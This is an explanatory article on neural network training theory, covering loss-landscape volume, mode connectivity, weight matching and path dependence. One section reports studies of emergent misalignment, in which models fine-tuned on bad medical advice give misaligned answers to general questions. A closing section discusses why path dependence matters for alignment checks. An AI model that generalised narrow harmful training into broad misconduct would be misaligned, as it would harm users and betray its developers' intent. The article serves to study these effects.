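Training data reduce the number of competing functions. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues combined this kind of calculation with the probabilities from random weights, and predicted well how complex the functions found by SGD would be. The prediction worked for both kinds of network, even though starting from more widely spread weights might also have disturbed training itself.

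### Where gradient descent and random sampling part ways

According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy much more volume than those that don't. If this is true, guessing weights until some fit should work about as well as training.

Tests of the volume hypothesis have disagreed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that Peleg and Hein found guessing to be worse than SGD with at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues found support for the hypothesis with much more data. Pakman and colleagues studied the range between these with 30, 300 and 600 images, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk steered away from accuracy levels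 it had already visited often. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the amount of data grew.

The design of the network matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied simple networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements. The table has low rank, which means that all its rows can be built from a few patterns. They proved that guessing gets worse as such networks get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data, although gradient descent is known to work well on this task. The reason is clear in the simplest networks, which just multiply tables of weights together. When such a network is very wide and its weights are random, the entries of the resulting table are nearly independent, so knowing the measured entries barely helps to predict the rest.

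Adding layers has the opposite effect. A product of many random tables is nearly always close to rank one, which means that its rows are all roughly multiples of the same pattern. Random sampling is then biased towards the right kind of answer, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing can become perfect as depth increases.

Gradient descent can therefore succeed where random sampling provably fails, so the close match in the digit experiment can't be a general law. There is still a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance between the two methods. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would act as a Bayesian sampler if the noise in its steps had the right strength and were the same in every direction and at every point on the landscape. In real training, the noise generally depends on both the direction and the current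 weights.

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), suggests another limit by showing that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn features. A network learns features when training changes its internal representations of inputs, instead of only recombining the representations that its random starting weights provide. Most large networks in practical use learn features, while the closest matches between SGD and random sampling come from small classification tasks.

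### Trading loss against volume

Two solutions rarely have exactly the same loss, so it is useful to know how much extra loss a larger volume can make up for. Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, answers this for a Bayesian sampler. The probability that the sampler ends near a given solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the maximum allowed loss is lowered. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

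For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2, so the interval around the flatter minimum is ten times as long.

With n examples, the sampler gives nearly equal probability to settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The relevant volume is therefore about n^−λ, and its negative logarithm is the term λ log n.

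Suppose two solutions have equal loss, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 12. With 10,000 examples, the odds in favour of the first are 10,000² to 1, or 10⁸ to 1. Even a small difference in loss can change this:

| Training examples | How much lower the loss is at λ = 12 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 10⁸ to 1 for λ = 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 4,500 to 1 for λ = 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 107,000 to 1 for λ = 12 |
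| 100,000 | 0.001 | About 10³³ to 1 for λ = 12 |

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the volume term grows only with the logarithm of n. A solution with more volume can therefore win when data are scarce but lose to one with lower loss as n grows. The odds are only approximate because the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly with n. They also assume a Bayesian sampler, so they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that it behaves like one.

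In biology, too, strong selection can lead populations to an outcome that few genotypes produce. In the DHFR map, working enzymes were rare, but uphill steps still led most simulated populations to a high peak. The number of genotypes that produce each outcome matters most when the outcomes have nearly equal fitness, or when the fitter one takes too long to appear.

Schaper and Louis's argument is about which phenotype arises first, and a rare but fitter one can still win if there is enough time for it to appear. The formula, by contrast, describes where a sampler ends up after unlimited time, so running it longer doesn't make the solution with less volume more likely.

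### Why narrow bad data can produce a broadly bad model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Language models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is puzzling because a model that behaved badly only in the narrow field would also fit the data.

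Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated why training finds the general solution. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Mixing good advice from other fields into the training data did not produce a model that often gave bad medical advice without being generally misaligned. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to remove general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

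They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss that grew as the model's output probabilities on non-medical questions moved away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach it.

The researchers compared the two solutions in three ways:

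| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Scale the fine-tuned changes up or down and measure the loss on the bad medical advice | The general solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller change |
| Stability under noise | Mix random noise into the fine-tuned changes | The narrow solution's loss rises faster |
| Stability under training | Remove the penalty and continue training | The narrow solution turns into the general one |

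The results held for three kinds of fine-tuning. The smallest added a single fixed vector to the model's activations, and the largest trained a bigger set of added weights.

Resistance to noise suggests that more of the nearby weight settings have a low loss, which fits the volume argument. But the general solution already has a lower loss, so it would have an advantage even if both solutions had the same volume. The third test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because gradient descent may be following a downhill path. Turner and colleagues did not measure λ or count weight settings.

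A comment on their post suggests that the general solution fits better because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. If it puts only 95% probability on a question being medical, it gives the bad answer a somewhat lower probability than a generally misaligned model would. A factor of 0.95 in probability adds 0.05 to the loss on an example, or about 300 to nL over 6,000 examples. A λ lower by 2 would offset only about 17 of that. If such uncertainty were that common, the difference in loss would matter far more than a modest difference in volume. The suggestion is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why the model represents so many kinds of bad behaviour together.

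Later work gives mixed support for a robust general solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports tests of 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour in other fields, which suggests the result doesn't depend on a particular way of training.

But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately and permanently. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Comparisons of the narrow and general solutions could depend on such features too, so the noise and efficiency tests would be worth repeating on data with matched answer lengths.

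## Do separately trained neural networks end in the same basin?

Counting weight settings shows how much of the weight space each function occupies, but not whether the good settings form one connected region or many scattered ones. Runs with different random seeds end at very different weights, so researchers test for a connection by measuring the loss along paths between the trained networks.

### Curved paths between minima

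In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays almost constant, on both the training data and new data (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, 2025). The networks they connected were therefore not in isolated minima, since any path between those would have to cross a ridge of higher loss. To find such a path, researchers can join two trained networks by two straight segments, then train the position of the bend to lower the average loss along the path while keeping the end points fixed. They call the existence of such a path mode connectivity, "mode" being another word for a minimum.

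For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, but the loss stays at zero along the circle.

The discovery recalls Fisher's guess that landscapes with many dimensions have ridges instead of separate peaks. Theorists have since proved a version of it for some very wide networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, one proof shows that all settings with a loss below any given value form one connected region in certain networks whose first hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples. For a dataset of a million pictures, that layer would need more than a million neurons.

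A curved path of low loss between two networks is fairly weak evidence that they are alike, because the path can bend through an enormous number of dimensions to avoid high loss. A straight line can't bend around high loss, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that there is often a severe barrier at its midpoint. Low loss along the whole line typically requires that the networks shared an early part of their training or that someone has aligned their weights.

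### A barrier caused by labelling alone

For two networks with weights A and B, the loss barrier is

barrier = max over t of { L[(1 − t)A + tB] − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)] },

where L is the loss and t runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. Some researchers subtract the plain average of L(A) and L(B) instead, which makes little difference when the two are close.

A large barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies each result by the neuron's output weight and adds the products. With the weights in the first row below, it computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x.

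| | Neuron 1 (input, output weight) | Neuron 2 (input, output weight) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Neurons swapped | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Midpoint | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Swapping the neurons only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. But a fraction t of the way along the straight line between the two versions, neuron 1 has both weights equal to 1 − 2t and neuron 2 has both equal to 2t − 1. The output there is (2t − 1)²x, which shrinks to zero at the midpoint. If the task is to output x and the inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error at the midpoint is 1, the same as for a network that ignores its input.

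Researchers call this freedom to reorder neurons permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, so three hidden layers of 512 neurons each have roughly 10^3500 combined orders. The random seed determines which of these a training run produces. Two runs of such a network would almost never produce the same order, even if they learned the same features.

### The conjecture of a single basin

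Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that nearly all of the barrier between separately trained networks comes from differences in how their neurons are ordered. Suitably reordering the neurons should therefore leave no barrier, provided the networks are sufficiently wide and the solutions are ones that stochastic gradient descent is likely to find. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had not refuted it.

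*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong forms of the conjecture. In the weak form, every pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. In the strong form, each network has a single reordering that removes its barriers with all the others, and only this form puts all the networks in one basin.

If we match network B to A and C to B, this also determines how C lines up with A, but matching C to A directly may give a different order of neurons. The doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents a method that avoids such contradictions by aligning all the networks to a shared arrangement.

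Another test removes the freedom to relabel neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes work by Lim and colleagues, who fixed some of each neuron's weights in advance so that the neurons were no longer interchangeable. When trained separately, these networks were linearly connected without any matching of their neurons. This supports the idea that labelling causes the barrier, although the fixed weights also give the runs something in common from the start.

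### How weight matching works

To test the conjecture on ordinary networks, researchers need a way to find a good order among an astronomical number. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed several methods. The fastest, weight matching, compares only the weights and needs no data:

1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For each possible pair of one neuron from A and one from B, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up all the products. A high score means that the two neurons have similar connections.
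3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's neurons accordingly.
4. Go through the other layers in random order, and keep repeating until nothing changes.

In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 of the original network scores −2 when paired with neuron 1 of the swapped network and +2 when paired with that network's neuron 2. Pairing the neurons crosswise gives a total of 4, while keeping the existing order gives −4, so the algorithm swaps them and the barrier disappears.

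Step 3 has a fast exact solution for one layer. But reordering one layer changes which connections correspond in the next, so the layers have to be solved together, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best overall order is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. Their algorithm usually takes seconds to a few minutes. Like an adaptive walk, it only makes changes that raise the total score, so it can stop at an order that is not the best. A barrier that remains after matching therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, because a better order may exist.

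Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing neurons that respond similarly to the same data, and learning an order of neurons that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The learned orders gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation. With these methods they reduced the barrier to zero between separately trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

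Researchers have constructed weight settings that solve a task but that no reordering of neurons can connect without a barrier of higher loss. Gradient descent doesn't normally find such settings. So the single basin, where it exists, is a property of the solutions that training reaches, not of the whole landscape.

### Why do the networks have to be wide?

The ResNet-20 networks in these experiments had to be 32 times as wide as usual, and another type of classifier, VGG-16, four times as wide. The common explanation is that a wider layer has more possible orders, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, tested this by leaving out the matching:

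| Network and dataset | Width | Barrier without matching | Barrier with weight matching | Accuracy lost without matching (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 16× | 0.013 | −0.003 | 0.5 |
| Simple network, clothing pictures | 16× | 0.056 | 0.155 | 2.5 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 0.066 | 0.177 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 0.087 | 0.173 | 2.7 |

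All the figures are for the midpoint. Matching clearly helped only on the handwritten digits, and randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging did little harm.

These barriers are low only after a correction. The midpoint network usually picks the right label but with too little confidence, which raises its loss. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied its outputs by a constant, chosen on a fifth of the test data, before measuring the loss on the rest.

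A small example shows why both the width and the correction matter. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons. Network A uses neurons 1 and 2 to compute a function f, and all the weights of its other neurons are zero. Network B uses neurons 3 and 4 to compute g. At the midpoint every weight is half its original size, so each signal passes through two halved weights, and the output is

¼f(x) + ¼g(x).

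If f and g both equal x, the output is x/2, and doubling it gives the right answer. With only two neurons, the swapped networks cancelled out, so no rescaling could have recovered the answer. The extra width lets A and B use separate neurons.

Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of two real networks and found that the resulting network's signals at layer ℓ were nearly proportional to the sum of the two original networks' signals. In theory, the factor is (1/2)^ℓ. This holds if each network's weights produce almost no output from the other's signals, which requires the weights to leave most directions unused. They do so when training includes enough weight decay, which keeps weights small. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the barriers were no longer low.

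In this example, f and g can be different functions. The midpoint averages their outputs, and averaging two good classifiers usually gives another good classifier, even if they make different mistakes. So at large widths, two networks can have a low barrier between them even if they share no features.

Matching nevertheless seems to find real similarities between networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of three widths, matched them in pairs, and moved a short way from each network towards its partner. Accuracy on test images rose by an average of 0.05 percentage points at four times the usual width, 0.12 at eight times and 0.18 at sixteen times, before falling towards the midpoint. Without matching, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction made almost no difference. The gains are tiny, but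 a merely flat direction would not explain them.

Increasing width also doesn't always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer networks that learn to imitate another network. As width increased, the barrier after matching fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

### Rescaling can make barriers unbounded

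Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones preserves a network's function, just as reordering its neurons does. Because networks can be rescaled this way, linear connectivity provably fails in some cases.

A network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns the input unchanged whenever w₁w₂ = 1. If that is its task, every such pair of weights is a perfect solution, including (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The midpoint of these two solutions is (5.05, 5.05), which multiplies the input by 25.5. For an input of 1, the squared error there is about 600. At the midpoint of (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100), it is about 6 million. Yet in both cases a curved path of perfect solutions joins the two endpoints, because we can gradually increase one weight while decreasing the other to keep their product at 1.

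Zhao and colleagues proved that the barrier between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large in any network with this kind of rescaling between its last two layers, provided that the network can fit the data perfectly and the desired outputs are not all zero. Under a further mild condition, this holds even after reordering the neurons between those two layers. The proof leaves open whether reordering neurons elsewhere could reduce the barrier.

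The proof is about which solutions exist, but training may never reach the extreme ones. Zhao and colleagues also showed that the barrier between rescaled versions of a solution is bounded if the weights stay below a fixed size. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it tends to keep weights small. For example, among positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the sum of squares is smallest at (1, 1), so weight decay pulls different runs towards that same balanced solution.

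Even curved paths can fail to connect two solutions in a narrow network. The weights (−1, −1) also solve the task, but any path there from (1, 1) has to take w₁ through 0, where the network outputs 0 for every input. Zhao and colleagues examined a more general case: networks without ReLU, with layers of equal width and data that allow a perfect fit. With l layers of weights, the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces. If each layer has at least two neurons, a suitable reordering of the neurons always moves one solution into the same piece as another. Shortcut connections between layers can also reduce the number of pieces, for example from four to three in a three-layer network with one neuron per layer.

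### Wider symmetries in transformers

Matching neurons is not enough to align two transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because their weights can also differ by a rotation. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. Before reading the vector, each layer normalises it, which essentially divides it by its length. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so if every layer reverses the rotation when it reads and applies it again when it writes, the transformer computes the same function with very different weights.

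Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, organised such changes into four classes:

| Class of change | What it allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Neurons in most layers |
| Semi-permutation | Splitting a unit into parts that add up to the original | ReLU neurons, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotation and reflection | The residual stream |
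| Invertible | Any change that the next table of weights can undo | Pairs of weight tables that multiply each other |

A transformer's attention heads move information between words or image patches. Each head multiplies pairs of weight tables, so an invertible change to one table can be cancelled by the inverse change to the other. The rescaling in the two-weight example is a simple case of this.

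Theus and colleagues aligned the transformers by learned matching, which starts from a version of weight matching and then adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. These adjustments don't change what the two original networks compute. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 with weight matching and 0.00 with learned matching. When they allowed only reordering in the residual stream, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45, so removing the barrier also required rotations. For two small language models of the GPT-2 type, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

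Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to much larger models, adjusting both networks instead of only one:

| Pair of networks | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
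| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on different text collections | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Pythia and OLMo are families of openly available language models. A language model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, and a barrier of b multiplies perplexity by e^b. A barrier of 0.18 therefore raises perplexity by 20%, while a barrier of 1.53 makes it 4.6 times as high. The OLMo results show that size alone doesn't ensure a low barrier. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training may also matter. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, so their training data were very similar.

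The low Pythia barriers probably overstate how well the models connect. Li and Shen used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both to learn the alignment and to measure the barrier. The two largest Pythia models have perplexities of about 13 on it, but one tenth of the way along the aligned path, perplexity falls to 9.7. Before learned matching, it was 16.2 at that point. The alignment seems to have adapted the intermediate networks to Wikipedia. It has many adjustable parameters that make this possible, since a rotation of the models' 4,096-number residual stream alone has about 8.4 million adjustable angles. If we measure from the low point instead of the ends, the barrier is about 0.48.

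The merged model also did worse on other tasks. The original Pythia model with 1 billion parameters answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly, while the merged model answered 64%. On another set, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. Two models can therefore appear almost connected on one kind of text even though merging them loses much of their ability on other tasks.

Weight matching, which aligns models without using any text, left the loss barrier between the 1-billion-parameter Pythia models at 4.75, slightly higher than with no alignment. For models of this size, the evidence for a shared basin depends on an alignment that researchers trained to produce a shared basin.

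### Do different optimizers reach different regions?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for large models, scales the step for each weight separately. The newer Muon adjusts a whole table of weights at once, making the step similarly strong in many directions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* whether the two optimizers lead to different parts of the landscape.

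Researchers trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets and aligned them by learned matching. Between models trained with the same optimizer, the loss barrier along a straight line averaged 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon, depending on the dataset. When they allowed the path one bend and trained its position, every average fell to 0.06 or less, so a single bend avoided most of the barrier that remained after alignment.

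A low-loss path with a bend also connected a larger AdamW model to a Muon model. The losses at the ends were 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss never exceeded 3.55 at the reported points in between. But the weights changed considerably along the path. Muon's weight matrices spread their effect more evenly across directions than AdamW's, which act very strongly in a few. The stable rank, which measures this evenness, rose from 61 to 140 in the layer the researchers examined. It hardly changed between two models trained with the same optimizer.

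The choice of optimizer thus makes one property of the weights repeatable, and comparing losses would not reveal it. A path connects the two kinds of solution in this case, but Zhang and colleagues proved that such a path does not always exist. They constructed a task for a network with two hidden neurons in which the perfect solutions form separate pieces. AdamW's limits on the weights select one piece and Muon's limits select another, and any path between them passes through a loss of at least ½. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, however, the perfect solutions within one optimizer's limits always form a single connected set. The theorem covers every solution within those limits, including any that training would not find.

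### From barriers to repeatability

Computing repeatability as a sum of squares requires sorting the outcomes into classes, and linear connection does not always allow this, as the earlier example with a loss of (xy)² showed. Researchers can instead report the share of pairs whose barrier is below some threshold. That share depends on the threshold and the alignment method. For example, the same two GPT-2 models count as unconnected under weight matching, with a barrier of 1.57, and as nearly connected under learned matching.

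A high barrier between two networks may mean only that the search for an alignment failed, but it can also reflect a real difference. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which language models that were not linearly connected generalised differently.

Two solutions can be connected by a path of constant zero loss and still compute different functions. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a desired output of 1. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. These solutions form one basin, with no barriers between them and no need for matching. But the solution (1, 0) uses only the first input and (0, 1) uses only the second, so on a new example with inputs 1 and 0, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

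Where training stops on this line depends on where it started. Both weights have the same gradient, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Beatty's marble ends in the same place wherever it starts because the bowl has a single lowest point. In a basin with a flat floor, the marble stops where it first reaches the floor, so runs from different starts end in the same basin with different functions.

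## When during training is a network's destination settled?

In the flat-floored basin, the starting weights alone determined where training stopped. Real training involves chance at every step, so a run's destination may not be settled until some time after the start. To find out when it is settled, researchers copy a partly trained network and finish its training twice.

### Training two copies of one network

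Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for some number of steps, then made two copies. They trained both copies to the end, each with its own data order and random alterations of the pictures. They then measured the barrier in error rate, rather than loss, along the straight line between the two finished networks. By making the copies at many steps, they could see when the remaining chance events stopped mattering, much as the citrate replays did with bacteria frozen at different generations.

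They called a network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points. Of the networks they copied before any training, only the smallest was stable. For the others, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started with identical weights. All of them became stable later:

| Network and dataset | When it became stable | Share of training |
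|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28th pass through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18th pass through the data | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length training run for every pair of copies, no matter how late they were made, and found that the barriers hardly changed.

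The table uses errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any tested point. Stability also determines only which linearly connected region a run ends in, and networks in the same region can compute different functions.

### One changed weight

The copies in this experiment received different data at every step, so it can't show how small a disturbance is enough to separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the noise. They trained both copies on the same pictures in the same order, and the only difference was a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen moment.

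At the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier between two ResNet-20 networks, and changing a single weight was enough. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. This fits with the later point, 3% of the way through training, that Frankle and colleagues found for the same type of network, because ordinary training noise disturbs the weights at every step rather than once.

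The two-weight network whose perfect solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = 1 shows how such sensitivity can arise and disappear. With small steps, descent from (0.010, −0.009) ends near (1, 1), because the sum of the two weights starts and stays positive. If we change the second weight to −0.011, the sum is negative and the run ends near (−1, −1). The midpoint of these two solutions is (0, 0), so a barrier separates them. Once a run has reached (0.5, 0.5), it still ends near (1, 1) if we change a weight by 0.002.

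In the example, the gap between the two runs grows exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance or the barrier between real networks. The example's two solutions also compute the same function, while the separated ResNets probably do not. Reordering the ResNets' neurons by weight matching did not lower the barriers, and pairs with larger barriers differed more in how they represented the same images. A better matching method might still lower the barriers.

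The length of the sensitive phase depends on the training setup. Larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Combining the last two helped further but did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes made at the very start.

Fine-tuning usually starts from a much more stable point, since pretrained networks tolerate changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones do. But more pretraining doesn't always improve stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the tasks, including judging whether a passage answers a question, the most heavily pretrained version produced the largest barriers. They speculate that BERT had become brittle by fitting its pretraining data too closely. Longer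 pretraining also sometimes made OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. In a highly path-dependent process, the circuits (groups of weights that carry out particular computations) that a network learns early vary between runs and shape everything that follows. If path dependence is low, runs reach the same result whatever they learn first.

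Several mechanisms could make training path-dependent. An early feature may solve so much of the task that later features receive no gradient. Some abilities may need several parts that are useless separately, the counterpart of reciprocal sign epistasis. A network may also have distinct, stable ways of representing the same world. Path dependence may be reduced if late transitions erase early circuits, the data favour one representation so strongly that every run finds it, or low-loss paths connect solutions that look very different.

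A small example shows both the first mechanism and an opposing one. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a desired output of 1. From zero weights, gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1), so the first feature supplies 0.9 of the output. If we instead set x₁ to 0 early in training, the second weight rises to 1. When the first feature returns, the error is already zero, so the first weight gets no gradient and the model ends at (0, 1).

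A little weight decay changes this by slowly moving the model along the line of solutions towards the one with the smallest weights, (0.3, 0.1). The same task can therefore look path-dependent if we stop training early, but not if we train long enough for the effects of the model's early history to disappear.

### Why it matters for alignment

Path dependence affects which methods can work for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Halfway through training, a model might still be simple enough for developers to check whether it answers questions honestly, but by the end it might not be. The result of the early check probably still holds for the final model if training is highly path-dependent, but it may not if late transitions replace the early circuits. Interventions made midway, such as adding special examples, are also more likely to last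 if training is path-dependent. Otherwise, later training may erase their effects.

Low path dependence would make results more consistent between laboratories, because similar training recipes would produce similar models. With high path dependence, small differences in implementation could make one model safe and another unsafe, so a laboratory that wanted to reproduce a safe model might have to copy the recipe exactly. High path dependence would also make it harder to predict a model from the simplicity or volume of the available solutions, because the solution found in training would depend on the order in which the network learned things.

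Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which case is real. They also asked, but didn't answer, whether a model's state halfway through training predicts the outcome when a separate run's final state doesn't, and vice versa.

### Seeds and deliberate nudges

In the comments on their post, one reader offered to bet that most current networks have basically no path dependence, because training replicates so well. Another reader responded with a small experiment, training a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, to separate two groups of points. A penalty on the sizes of the weights changed the boundary the network drew. When the reader applied the penalty for only about 100 steps and then removed it, the network ended with a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

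Nearly all random starts could therefore lead to one end point while a simple nudge leads to another. The reader's hypothetical example was an outcome that random seeds produce once in 10¹⁵ runs. Selecting that outcome takes about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a brief change to the training rule could easily supply them. The first reader accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path still makes no difference in ordinary training.

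The disagreement disappears if we measure the two things separately. In these invented cases, a model ends up with either property A or property B:

| Case | Chance of A, random seeds | Chance of A after the nudge | Repeatability across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds agree, nudge fades | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seeds agree, nudge redirects training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seeds differ, nudge only reshuffles the outcomes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
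| Seeds differ, nudge decides the outcome | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Repeatability can't distinguish the first case from the second, or the third from the fourth, so comparing seeds is not enough to tell a developer whether an early intervention will work. The developer has to try it. The third case also shows that the butterfly effect is useless for steering if nobody can predict where a tiny random change might send a run.

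Another commenter doubted that one answer would cover all kinds of training. Hubinger agreed and added that developers could try to influence path dependence. Yet another commenter expected path dependence to be strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model's own behaviour affects the data it learns from next.

### What grokking changes

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later, which makes it a natural place to look for a late transition that makes the training path irrelevant. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared grokked networks with networks that had learned the same task steadily. Both kinds learned the same features, but the efficiency with which they encoded those features could differ greatly. In one regime of steady training, the researchers could compress the networks five times as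 much as grokked ones.

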